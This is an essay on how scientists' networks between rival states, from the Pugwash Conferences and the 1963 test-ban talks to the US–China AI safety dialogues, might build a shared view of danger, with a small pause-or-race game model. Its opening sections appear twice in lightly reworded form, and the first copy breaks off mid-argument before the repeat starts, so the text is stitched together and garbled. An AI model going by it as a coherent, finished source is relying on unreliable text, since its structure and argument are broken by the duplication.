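# Scientists' networks across rival states and the building of a shared view of danger, from Pugwash to the US–China AI dialogues

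## How could scientists from rival states lead their governments to fear the same danger?

During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists met in private to argue about nuclear weapons, and some of them reported what they heard to their governments. The best-known venue was the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which began in 1957. Since October 2023, Chinese and Western AI researchers have held a comparable series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). It addresses extreme AI risks, meaning large-scale harm such as loss of human control over AI systems or AI-aided cyber and biological attacks. Both series reflect the hope that scientists can agree about a danger before their governments do, and that their agreement will then influence those governments.

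A government's threat perception is what it believes could do it grave harm and how likely it thinks that harm is. Rival governments nearly always fear each other, but that doesn't mean they fear the same danger. In 1960, for example, Washington and Moscow each dreaded the other's missiles. Rival governments share a threat perception when they fear the same danger, such as a nuclear war that starts by accident, and each knows that the other does.

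Great powers form a concert when they consult one another and restrain themselves to manage common dangers. The usual model is Europe after 1815. When Belgium revolted against Dutch rule in 1830, the five great powers sent envoys to a conference in London instead of going to war with one another. The men who ran that concert shared an outlook and often knew one another personally. This is one reason to ask whether networks of scientists could play a similar role among states whose leaders have much less in common.

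### Talks outside official channels

Diplomats classify talks between rivals by who takes part. Track I talks are official talks between governments, such as the negotiations that produced the 1972 treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. In Track 1.5 talks, officials take part unofficially alongside private experts. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, gives the example of the China–U.S. Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue, which ran from 2004 to 2019 and brought think-tank experts and retired officials together with serving officials and military officers. Track II talks involve only private individuals. After 2018, NTI set up one in which American and Russian specialists discussed how cyberattacks could endanger nuclear weapons.

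Neither Track 1.5 nor Track II talks carry official weight. Specialists at the United States Institute of Peace say that such talks work best when they have some connection to formal policy, and that participants need ways to pass on what they learned, such as confidential briefings and memos. Montville co-wrote the 1981 article that first put the idea of track two diplomacy into print. In *Track Two Diplomacy*, he recalls the Oslo talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, which began as Track II and ended in the official accords of 1993. Many of the negotiators had known one another for years through unofficial meetings, and when one Palestinian participant fell gravely ill, the press reported Israelis in tears at the hospital bed. But the leaders above them had not shared that experience, and Montville still regards the transfer of such trust to leaders and publics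 as an unsolved problem.

### What makes experts an epistemic community

Friendship across a border isn't enough to give governments a common view of a danger. Political scientists have a name for the kind of group that might: an epistemic community. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the essay that opened a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy there. Its members have four things in common:

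1. principles, which give them a reason to act at all;
2. beliefs about causes, which link possible policies to outcomes;
3. tests of validity, by which they decide among themselves what counts as knowledge;
4. a policy aim, a set of problems on which they use their skills in the belief that people will be better off for it.

The scientists who worked to protect the ozone layer formed such a network. They thought the layer was worth protecting and believed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying it. They judged that belief by the usual standards of atmospheric science, and they wanted governments to ban the gases.

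In *The Limits of Epistemic Communities*, Cross (2015) looked for signs of an epistemic community among analysts at the European Union's Intelligence Analysis Centre: results that went beyond the agency's formal task, frequent informal deliberation, and a professional culture independent of the agency. She found little of any of them. The analysts are experts, but they have no policy aim of their own, and their profession's secrecy discourages the open argument through which experts come to agree on how to judge whether a claim is valid. Cross lists defence-industry and computing experts among the other professions that prize secrecy, which suggests that it may also be hard to build such a community out of weapons designers or the staff of AI companies.

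Part of a field can also form an epistemic community when the whole field does not. In Haas's view, economists as a whole are a profession because they share methods but no commitment to a policy, while Keynesians may form an epistemic community. In the politics of whaling, the whale scientists were an epistemic community, while the industry's managers and the environmental lobby were interest groups. Haas's test is whether members withdraw from the policy debate when evidence undermines their beliefs about causes, as those of an epistemic community do and those of an interest group do not. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, adds that experts lose their authority with the officials they are trying to persuade if their policy goals come from something other than their expertise.

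### The chain of influence

For scientists' contacts to change what two rival states do, five things have to happen:

1. Scientists on both sides reach the same view of a danger.
2. They carry that view home.
3. People with power accept it.
4. Each government learns that the other accepts it too.
5. Both governments change their policy.

Step 1 requires scientists on both sides to end up with the same view of the danger, but one side can reach it first. In the political scientist Emanuel Adler's account of nuclear arms control, a purely American community worked out the ideas that other states later took up.

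Step 4 is the least obvious of the five, and a small example with invented numbers shows why it belongs there. Two states are developing a dangerous technology. Each can pause or race. Suppose both governments privately fear the technology so much that each would rather pause together with its rival than win by racing alone. The worst outcome for either is to pause while the other races. Each then values the possible outcomes as follows:

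| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Own state pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Own state races | 2 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability a government assigns to its rival pausing. On average, pausing is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. So the government does better by pausing only if *p* is greater than one half.

Now suppose that neither government knows what the other fears. Each puts the chance that its rival is afraid at 40 per cent, and assumes that an unafraid rival would race whatever happened. Then *p* can be at most 0.4. Even at 0.4, pausing is worth 1.2 and racing is worth 1.4, so both race. Each gets 1, although both would have got 3 by pausing, and each chose sensibly given what it believed. If each government instead put the chance that its rival was afraid at 80 per cent, and expected an afraid rival to pause, pausing would be worth 2.4 and racing 1.8.

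Each government has to learn that the other is afraid, though. A government that knows its rival is afraid should still race if it thinks the rival is unaware that the fear is shared, because even an afraid rival will race if it expects a race. The definition of shared threat perception therefore includes each side's knowledge of the other's fear. *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program* (Adler and Haas 2009, the Spanish translation of a 1992 essay) makes a similar, more general point that policy coordination ultimately rests on consent and mutual expectations.

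Several writers think that the contest over artificial superintelligence (ASI), a hypothetical AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, has this structure. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call it a trust dilemma, in which states prefer mutual restraint and will race only if they believe others will. But Katzke and Futerman assume that states are rational and already well informed about what ASI would mean, so they take for granted most of what steps 1 to 3 are supposed to bring about.

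The conclusion fails if racing alone is worth 4 instead of 2. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and knowing that the rival is afraid makes no difference. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, built a two-state model in which both situations occur. They set the chance of catastrophe from racing at 15 per cent and asked how bad a loss of control must look, compared with the prize for winning, before a pause serves each state's interest. When it looks bad enough, the two states are in the model's Trust world, where both would like to pause but each fears being the only one to do so. Otherwise they are in Preemption, where both race even if they admit that the race will probably end in ruin. Preemption is most likely when the two are nearly level in the race.

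In another case, the leader is worried enough to pause, but the laggard sees a chance to overtake and keeps racing, so learning that a rival is afraid can encourage a government to press ahead. A government may also understand the danger and accept it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative is to fall behind. Scientists therefore have to make their governments fear the danger more than they value winning the race.

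### What scientists can do that diplomats cannot

The case for scientists is strongest at steps 1 and 2. Two chemists from hostile countries can check each other's figures on how fast a gas destroys ozone, even if they disagree about everything else, because they learned the same methods and accept the same tests. A diplomat's claim about what his government will tolerate cannot be checked this way. Scientists also come to Track II talks without instructions. Participants usually know their government's position, but USIP's specialists note that nobody expects them to defend it, so they are free to say that the other side has a point. Officials can sometimes speak more freely too. According to NTI, American and Soviet officials made progress towards the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967 on a hike near Lake Geneva. Once scientists return home, their governments may listen to them when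 they would not listen to others, since modern governments depend on scientists for advice on subjects that ministers do not understand.

None of this helps much with step 4. Haas is explicit that experts supply information about how physical or social processes work, not guesses about other people's intentions. A physicist's expertise doesn't cover what a rival cabinet believes or what it will do about it. A visiting scientist can report that ministers at home are worried, but a government that meant to race would want its rival to believe that too, so the report is weak evidence by itself. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that mistrustful states reassure each other through costly signals, moves that an untrustworthy state would find too risky to imitate. Publicly halting a weapons programme before the rival does would be one. Katzke and Futerman rely on verification,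 ways for one state to check that another is keeping an agreement. Scientists can help design the checks, but only governments can agree to them.

Scientists can fail at the earlier steps as well. They cannot order governments to act, and Haas observes that when they are divided, politics tends to settle the issue. He adds that faith in scientific method does not make them immune to pressure from the institutions they work for. Where the state picks the delegates, briefs them and reads their reports, a foreign colleague cannot easily tell whether a delegate has really changed their mind. Some scientists also build the technology under discussion, and officials can easily discount a warning from people whose funding or competitive position depends on it.

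### Do governments listen only when the advice suits them?

A serious alternative explanation is that leaders first decide what they want and then pick the scientists who recommend it. Boswell (2009) argues that policymakers are just as likely to value expert knowledge because it lends authority to their existing preferences, or makes them look capable of sound decisions, as because it improves policy. Haas accepts much of this. He writes that officials may seek advice to justify a policy they have already chosen, and can point to the experts if it goes wrong. He also reports that earlier studies found scientists had only slight and passing effects on American policy.

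His answer is that leaders can heed only the advice that serves their interests if they know what those interests are. After a shock, or when nobody in the cabinet understands a technology, they may not know, and whoever explains the problem then also helps decide what the state wants. Experts whom leaders call in for political cover can end up steering policy in a direction the leaders had not planned.

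I find this persuasive as an account of what *can* happen, but it has a limit that matters for nuclear weapons and AI.

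## How could scientists from rival states lead their governments to fear the same danger?

During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists met in private to argue about nuclear weapons, and some of them told their governments what they had heard. The best-known venue was the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which began in 1957. Since October 2023, Chinese and Western AI researchers have held a comparable series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), on extreme AI risks, meaning large-scale harm such as loss of human control over AI systems or AI-aided cyber and biological attacks. Both series rest on the hope that scientists can agree about a danger before their governments do, and that their agreement will then influence those governments.

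This question is about threat perception, meaning what a government believes could do it grave harm and how likely it thinks that harm is. Rival governments nearly always fear each other, but that is different from fearing the same danger. In 1960, for example, Washington feared Soviet missiles and Moscow feared American ones. Rival governments share a threat perception when they fear the same danger, such as a nuclear war that starts by accident, and each knows that the other does.

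Great powers form a concert when they consult one another and restrain themselves to manage common dangers. The usual model is Europe after 1815. When Belgium revolted against Dutch rule in 1830, for example, the five great powers sent envoys to a conference in London instead of going to war with one another. The men who ran that concert shared an outlook and often knew one another personally, which is one reason to ask whether networks of scientists could connect states in a similar way when their leaders have much less in common.

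### Talks outside official channels

Diplomats classify talks between rivals by who takes part. Track I talks are official talks between governments, such as the negotiations that produced the 1972 treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. In Track 1.5 talks, officials take part unofficially alongside private experts. One example, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, is the China–U.S. Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue, which ran from 2004 to 2019 and brought think-tank experts and retired officials together with serving officials and military officers. Track II talks involve only private individuals. After 2018, NTI set up such talks between American and Russian specialists on how cyberattacks could endanger nuclear weapons.

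Neither Track 1.5 nor Track II talks carry official weight. Specialists at the United States Institute of Peace say that such talks work best when they have some connection to formal policy, and that participants need ways to pass on what they learned, such as confidential briefings and memos. Montville, who co-wrote the 1981 article that first put the idea of track two diplomacy into print, regards the transfer of trust from participants to their leaders and publics as an unsolved problem. In *Track Two Diplomacy*, he recalls the Oslo talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, which began as Track II and ended in the official accords of 1993. When one Palestinian participant fell gravely ill, the press reported Israelis in tears at the hospital bed. Many of the negotiators had known one another for years through unofficial meetings, but their leaders and publics had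 no such history.

### What makes experts an epistemic community

Friendship across a border isn't enough to give governments a common view of a danger. Political scientists have a name for the kind of group that might: an epistemic community. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the essay that opened a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy there. Its members have four things in common:

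1. principles, which give them a reason to act at all;
2. beliefs about causes, which link possible policies to outcomes;
3. tests of validity, by which they decide among themselves what counts as knowledge;
4. a policy aim, a set of problems on which they use their skills in the belief that people will be better off for it.

The scientists who worked to protect the ozone layer qualify. They thought the layer was worth protecting, and they believed that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying it. They judged that belief by the usual tests of atmospheric science, and they wanted governments to ban the gases.

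The analysts at the European Union's Intelligence Analysis Centre are experts, but they do not form an epistemic community. In *The Limits of Epistemic Communities*, Cross (2015) looked for three signs of one: results that went beyond the agency's formal task, frequent informal deliberation, and a professional culture independent of the agency. Cross found little of any of them. The analysts have no policy aim of their own, and their profession's secrecy discourages the open argument through which experts come to share tests of validity. Cross lists defence-industry and computing experts among the other professions that prize secrecy, so it may also be hard to build such a community from weapons designers or the staff of AI companies.

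Sometimes only part of a field forms an epistemic community. In Haas's view, economists as a whole are a profession, because they share methods but no commitment to a policy, while Keynesians may form an epistemic community. In the politics of whaling, the whale scientists were such a community, while the industry's managers and the environmental lobby were interest groups. Haas distinguishes the two by what they do when evidence undermines their beliefs about causes. Members of an epistemic community withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group carries on. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) adds that experts lose their authority with the officials they are trying to persuade if their policy goals come from some motive other than their expertise.

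### The chain of influence

For scientists' contacts to change what two rival states do, five things have to happen:

1. Scientists on both sides reach the same view of a danger.
2. They carry that view home.
3. People with power accept it.
4. Each government learns that the other accepts it too.
5. Both governments change their policy.

Step 1 requires both sides to end up with the same view of the danger, but their scientists need not discover it together. In the political scientist Emanuel Adler's account of nuclear arms control, a purely American community worked out ideas that other states later took up.

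Step 4 is the least obvious of the five, and a small example with invented numbers shows why it belongs there. Two states are developing a dangerous technology. Each can pause or race. Suppose both governments privately fear the technology so much that each would rather pause together with its rival than win by racing alone. The worst outcome for either is to pause while the other races. Each then values the possible outcomes as follows:

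| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Own state pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Own state races | 2 | 1 |

If a government thinks its rival will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. So the government does better to pause only if *p* is greater than one half.

Now suppose that neither government knows what the other fears. Each puts the chance that its rival is afraid at 40 per cent, and assumes that an unafraid rival would race regardless. Then *p* is at most 0.4, and even at 0.4 pausing is worth 1.2 and racing 1.4, so both race. Each gets 1, though both would have got 3 by pausing, and each chose sensibly given what it believed. If each government instead put the chance that its rival is afraid at 80 per cent, and expected an afraid rival to pause, pausing would be worth 2.4 and racing 1.8.

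Each government has to learn that the other is afraid, though. A government that knows its rival is afraid should still race if it thinks the rival doesn't know that it is afraid too, because a rival that expects a race will race despite its fear. This is why the definition of shared threat perception includes each side's knowledge of the other's fear. Adler and Haas make a similar general point in *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program* (2009), the Spanish translation of a 1992 essay, where they write that policy coordination ultimately rests on consent and mutual expectations.

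Some writers think the contest over artificial superintelligence (ASI), a hypothetical AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, has this structure. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call it a trust dilemma, in which states prefer mutual restraint and will race only if they believe others will. But they assume that states are rational and already well informed about what ASI would mean, which is most of what steps 1 to 3 have to bring about.

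If racing alone is worth 4 instead of 2 in the table, the result reverses. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, and knowing that the rival is afraid makes no difference. This is the prisoner's dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-state model in which both situations occur. It sets the chance of catastrophe from racing at 15 per cent and calculates how bad a loss of control must look, compared with the prize for winning, before a pause serves each state's interest. When it looks bad enough, the states can be in the situation the model labels Trust, where both would like to pause but each is afraid of being the only one. When it doesn't, they are in Preemption, where both race even if they admit that the race will probably end in ruin. Preemption is most likely when the two states are nearly level.

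Fear on one side can also encourage the other to keep racing, because a laggard that learns the leader is worried enough to pause may see a chance to overtake. Even a government that understands the danger may accept it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative is to fall behind. So scientists have to make their governments fear the danger more than they want to win the race.

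### What scientists can and cannot do

The case for scientists is strongest at steps 1 and 2. Chemists from hostile countries can check each other's figures on how fast a gas destroys ozone because they learned the same methods and accept the same tests, but nobody can check a diplomat's claim about what his government will tolerate that way. Scientists also come to Track II talks without instructions. They usually know their government's position, but USIP's specialists note that nobody necessarily expects them to defend it, so they are free to admit that the other side has a point. Officials can sometimes speak more freely too, and NTI recalls that American and Soviet officials made progress towards the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967 on a hike near Lake Geneva. Once home, scientists may also be heard when others would not, because modern governments depend on them for advice on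 subjects that ministers do not understand.

None of this helps much with step 4. Haas is explicit that experts supply information about how physical or social processes work, not guesses about other people's intentions. A physicist has no special expertise in what a rival cabinet believes or what it will do about it. A visiting scientist can report that ministers at home are worried, but a government that meant to race would want its rival to believe exactly that, so the report is weak evidence by itself. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that mistrustful states can reassure each other through costly signals, moves that an untrustworthy state would be less willing to risk, such as being the first to halt a weapons programme, in plain view. Katzke and Futerman rely on verification, ways for one state to check that another keeps an agreement. Scientists can help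 to design the checks, but only governments can agree to them.

Scientists can fail at the earlier steps as well. They cannot order governments to act, and Haas observes that when they disagree among themselves, politics tends to settle the issue. He adds that a common faith in scientific method does not make them immune to pressure from the institutions they work for. Where the state picks the delegates, briefs them and reads their reports, a foreign colleague cannot easily tell whether a delegate has really changed their mind. Some scientists also build the technology under discussion, and an official can easily discount a warning from people whose funding or competitive position depends on it.

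### Do governments listen only when the advice suits them?

A serious rival explanation is that leaders already know what they want and pick the scientists who recommend it. Boswell (2009) argues that policymakers are as likely to value expert knowledge for lending authority to their preferences, or for making them look capable of sound decisions, as for improving policy. Haas accepts much of this. He writes that officials may seek advice to justify a policy they already favour, and can point to the experts if it goes wrong. He also reports that earlier studies of scientists' influence on American policy had found only small, temporary effects.

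He answers that leaders may not know their own interests well enough to heed only the advice that serves them. This uncertainty can arise after a shock, or when the cabinet faces a technology that none of its members understand. Whoever explains the problem then also helps define the state's interests. Even experts brought in to provide political cover can end up steering policy in a direction the leaders had not planned.

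That is plausible, but one of the studies in Haas's own volume points to a limit. John Ikenberry, who examined the economists behind the British and American plans for the postwar economy, found that expert agreement was possible only in areas removed from day-to-day politics. Nuclear weapons have never been such an area, and advanced AI no longer is. So in both cases the burden of proof falls on those who credit the scientists. Haas's contributors tried to meet it by comparing policymakers' beliefs before and after a country's experts became active, and by comparing countries with and without an active expert community. For the nuclear case, the strongest evidence would be a government that changed its position after hearing the scientists, when nothing else had given it a reason to.

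## How did Pugwash begin, and what part did scientists play in the 1963 test ban?

Pugwash and the 1963 test ban grew out of the same alarm about nuclear testing, so the treaty is the first place to look for evidence that scientists persuaded a government.

### Fallout and the Russell–Einstein Manifesto

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific that exploded with much more force than its designers had expected. Radioactive debris, or fallout, came down on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, outside the zone that the Americans had closed to shipping. The crew developed radiation sickness and one man died. According to *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018), the move from atomic to hydrogen bombs had been quick and secret, and the accident ended the secrecy. Scientists then disputed official claims that fallout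 did little harm.

Governments already knew of the danger. In *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Krige, Evangelista, Clavarino et al., 2019), the historian John Krige points out that thousands of Japanese had died of radiation sickness after the 1945 bombings, and that a secret 1954 British report had described what fallout from a Soviet attack would do to Britain.

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, which he had written in close cooperation with the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie. It warned that hydrogen bombs had put the future of the human race in doubt, and it called on scientists from East and West to discuss the danger at a conference. Albert Einstein was among its eleven signatories, and only one, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, came from the Communist bloc. Joliot-Curie headed the World Federation of Scientific Workers,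 a Communist-led body, so Russell insisted that the conference have no tie to it or to any other organisation.

### Eaton's money and Rotblat's rules

Cyrus Eaton, a rich Ohio industrialist, wrote to Russell within days and offered to pay for the conference if it met at his lodge in Pugwash, the Canadian fishing village where he was born. *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse, 2020) describes how Russell's group turned down both Eaton and the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis, who wanted the scientists to meet in Monte Carlo. The group planned to meet in New Delhi in January 1957, but the Suez crisis made travel too uncertain, so it went back to Eaton. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries gathered at his lodge. They wanted to influence governments, to keep a channel open between scientists in the two blocs, and to educate the public.

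A Continuing Committee of five ran the series between meetings and chose the topics, places and guests. Its members were Russell, the British physicist Cecil Powell, the American biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch, the Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobel'tsyn and Joseph Rotblat, who did most of the organising. Rotblat was secretary general from 1959 to 1973 and held the committee's only permanent seat. He was a Polish-born physicist in London who had left the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. In *The Early Days of Pugwash*, Rotblat (2001) recalled that the project's scientists had wanted a bomb to deter Hitler from using his, although the Germans had practically given up on theirs by 1942.

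The committee invited people as individuals, not as representatives of a government or an organisation. Sessions were closed, under the motto "Private but not secret!" The committee sent the proceedings to participants and heads of state, kept them from the press, and published a short statement of findings. In private, scientists could work through the points that were holding up official disarmament talks. The size of a conference also mattered. Two conferences met in England in 1962, a small one in Cambridge and a large one in London. The physicist Dyson (1962) reported in *Pugwash 1962* that everyone who went to both found the small one much more useful.

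Eaton paid for the first two conferences and hosted the fifth, and his assistant Betty Royon and her staff worked through the night to type up the day's discussions. Rotblat thought that a 1959 meeting in Austria was less effective because it lacked such organisation. But Eaton was also a friend of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, and he gave interviews about the conferences as though they were his own. In 1960 he accepted the Lenin Peace Prize. That autumn the three American members of the committee, which had grown to nine, announced in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that he would fund no more meetings. Pugwash got by on private gifts and what Rotblat called a "shoestring" budget. During the 1960s the national academy of each host country began to pay. This funding was steadier, and the academies also dealt with governments on Pugwash's behalf.

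### Whom the delegates answered to

Soviet members attended Pugwash meetings only when their political leaders allowed it, and sometimes because those leaders asked them to. Their translator, Vladimir Pavlichenko, worked for the KGB, and his presence limited what they could say. A Soviet scientist might still talk freely to a trusted Western colleague on a walk. Soviet authorities also decided which Czechoslovak scientists could attend, and Beijing had similar control over Chinese delegates.

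Moscow wanted publicity from the meetings as well. At the end of the 1950s Eaton's office sent a questionnaire on the future of Pugwash to 35,000 scientists. Most of the Westerners who replied preferred small groups working on specific problems, while an overwhelming majority of the Soviet scientists wanted large open meetings that would sway public opinion. The response rate was 83 per cent in the Soviet Union and 20 per cent in the West. The Soviet Academy of Sciences ran the Soviet part of the survey, so the Soviet replies probably reflect the government's wishes more than individual scientists' views.

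American delegates had more freedom but feared attack at home. The committee had planned to meet in Moscow in 1960, but several Americans withdrew as that year's presidential campaign grew more bitter. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had to explain this to the baffled Soviet member Aleksandr Topchiev. Wiesner, who became President Kennedy's science adviser within months, also said that he and his colleagues had spent two years trying to win their government's support for Pugwash.

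As Evangelista and colleagues point out, American delegates at times kept in close touch with the White House, which made them more credible to their foreign counterparts. But in the early 1960s the State Department forbade advisers to the government's arms control agency to pursue separate contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. Krige thinks it made no difference whether Wiesner attended as a private person or as an official, because he could be relied on to put forward the views under discussion in Washington without coaching.

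Congress was more hostile. In 1961 the Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee published a staff analysis of the conferences, which Evangelista cites as an example of the criticism that, at its worst, treated Pugwash as a Communist front serving Soviet foreign policy. Senator Thomas Dodd, a leading figure on the subcommittee, had threatened Eaton in 1960 with an old law against private dealings with foreign governments. Dodd later became one of the test ban's loudest opponents.

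The rule about individuals therefore described little more than how the committee sent its invitations. Rabinowitch had seen why by 1959, when he wrote to Rotblat that scientists could rouse world opinion without caring whether they looked respectable, but could carry messages between governments only if those governments trusted them. Official supervision of Soviet delegates at least made it more likely that what they heard would reach the Kremlin.

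### The experts at Geneva

Scientists first took a direct part in the test-ban negotiations outside Pugwash, as government-appointed delegates. In 1957 American and Soviet diplomats both suggested a ban on testing as a manageable first step towards disarmament, but they disagreed about verification. According to Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory, a centre for seismology at Columbia University, Washington wanted controls in place before it signed anything, since a closed society could test in secret, while Moscow suspected that inspections without a treaty would serve American spies. President Eisenhower proposed that scientists first work out how to monitor a ban. Khrushchev objected that this would only cause delay and that technical experts could not solve political problems, but he agreed in May 1958.

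The Conference of Experts met in Geneva that July and August, with scientists from four Western and four Communist countries. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* describes 30 sessions in which they reviewed ways of detecting an explosion from sound waves in the air and sea, seismic waves in the ground, radio signals and radioactive debris. Underground tests were the hardest to detect, because the shock from a small bomb looks much like a small earthquake. The experts had measurements from only one underground explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons (a kiloton is the force of 1,000 tons of TNT). They still agreed that a system of control posts was technically feasible, and negotiations for a treaty opened on 31 October 1958. Rabinowitch hoped that scientists of any ideology could agree on an international problem once it was put in scientific terms.

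The agreement broke down over new data. In October 1958 the United States set off seven more underground explosions, and American seismologists concluded from them that small tests would be considerably harder to detect than the experts had believed. Soviet and American scientists met again in November 1959 to discuss the results, and disagreed about nearly everything. The Soviet side said that the Benioff, the standard seismograph the Americans had used, distorted the signal. It also wanted to leave out readings taken between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, which the Americans called bad statistics.

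These choices produced two formulas for the seismic magnitude *M* of a bomb with a yield of *Y* kilotons:

- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

For a one-kiloton bomb, log *Y* is zero, so the formulas give magnitudes of 3.65 and 4.2. They agree at about 45 kilotons, so the dispute was mainly about small bombs, the kind a country would use to cheat. Weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, so a bomb that registers at 3.65 could be confused with many more earthquakes than one that registers at 4.2. In 1958 the experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans now said 25,000. The Soviet scientists said 7,400 and then, in their final report, 3,000.

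A second dispute concerned deliberate concealment. Scientists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US Air Force, had calculated that setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity might weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. If so, a 300-kiloton explosion, 20 times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, could pass for one kiloton. Albert Latter, who opposed a test ban, and Hans Bethe, who supported one, both defended the theory at Geneva. One Soviet scientist replied that the cavity would make essentially no difference, and another that it might strengthen the signal. The Soviet chairman, Yevgeny Fedorov, asked whether Latter had come to help end testing or to prevent that.

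Bethe's stance suggests that the Americans were not simply defending their preferred policy. Barth found no instruction telling them to stress disagreement, and no sign that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own case. Yet the scientists divided entirely along national lines. Haas's definition of an epistemic community requires shared tests of validity, and the two sides could not agree on which readings to count. When data are thin, experts have to decide how cautious to be. The Americans worried about missing a secret test, while Fedorov worried about losing the technical basis for a treaty.

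Later research moved the Americans part of the way toward the figure of 3,000. In March 1963 the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1963) reported testimony to Congress that the Soviet Union had only a third to a half as many earthquakes resembling a given explosion as experts had expected. Applying the same correction to the worldwide figure of 25,000 would give about 8,000 to 12,500, which is close to the 1958 estimate but still far above 3,000.

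### The sealed boxes

The talks dragged on through the collapse of the 1960 Paris summit, and in 1961 the Soviet Union began testing again. That November it rejected on-site inspection altogether, having earlier accepted the principle. Soviet delegates said that each country's own stations were enough. According to United Nations records of the disarmament talks at Geneva, one of them pointed out that stations in Sweden, Finland and Japan had recorded an American underground test in New Mexico. But it was harder to prove that a bomb had caused a tremor than to record one.

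According to British Pugwash (2025), American and Soviet scientists at a 1962 Pugwash meeting proposed getting round the deadlock by placing sealed, unmanned "black boxes" of seismic instruments in the states being monitored. In the version that American officials described to Congress, these would have been large underground vaults, opened only when an international commission visited. No foreign staff would live on site, which partly addressed the Soviet fear of spies, and the host country could not doctor the records, which partly addressed the American fear of cheating. The stations would also be much closer to suspicious events than any instrument outside the Soviet Union.

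The idea reached governments quickly. By early November 1962 the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, had read out a memorandum from Khrushchev that offered two or three such stations. In December a British minister told parliament that the stations could help with detection but could not identify every tremor, so some inspections would still be needed (Hansard, 1962). American officials took a similar line, telling Congress in March 1963 that the stations would improve the identification of earthquakes by 15 to 60 per cent.

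Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, told Kuznetsov that he was "highly skeptical" of the Pugwash reports on automatic stations, because no trained American seismologist had been at the conference. Pugwash had assembled eminent, well-connected physicists, but the question required expertise in seismology.

### Three inspections or eight

By then the argument had narrowed to how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit the sites of unexplained tremors. The figures below come from Jacobson and Stein's *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966), Dean and FAS.

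| Period | Soviet offer per year | American demand per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 to early 1961 | 3 | 20 |
| Late 1961 to autumn 1962 | none | 12 to 20 |
| November 1962 | 2 or 3 | 8 to 10 |
| March 1963 | 2 or 3 | 7 |

In February 1963 Kuznetsov announced at Geneva that Dean had offered him three stations and three inspections the previous autumn. Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, denied it. By his account, Kuznetsov asked in late October whether Washington could accept two or three of each. Dean answered "emphatically no", but added that the Americans would be reasonable if Moscow accepted the principle. In November Kuznetsov reminded Dean that he had earlier spoken of a "small" number, and Dean told him that this meant something nearer eight to ten. Dean wrote his account three months later, to clear himself, so it isn't neutral evidence. Even so, it shows how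 the misunderstanding could have arisen, since a Soviet listener could have taken "small" and "reasonable" to mean three when an American meant ten.

Dean said that the number of inspections had to follow from the science. Washington wanted one inspection for every five unidentified tremors, which meant 12 a year by the Soviet estimate of 60 tremors and up to 20 by the American estimate of as many as 100. But in March 1963 American officials counted 75 unidentified tremors a year and were asking for only seven inspections, instead of the 15 that one in five would have given. They argued that location and intelligence reports made many of the 75 less suspicious, which is sensible, but nobody could derive the number seven from that.

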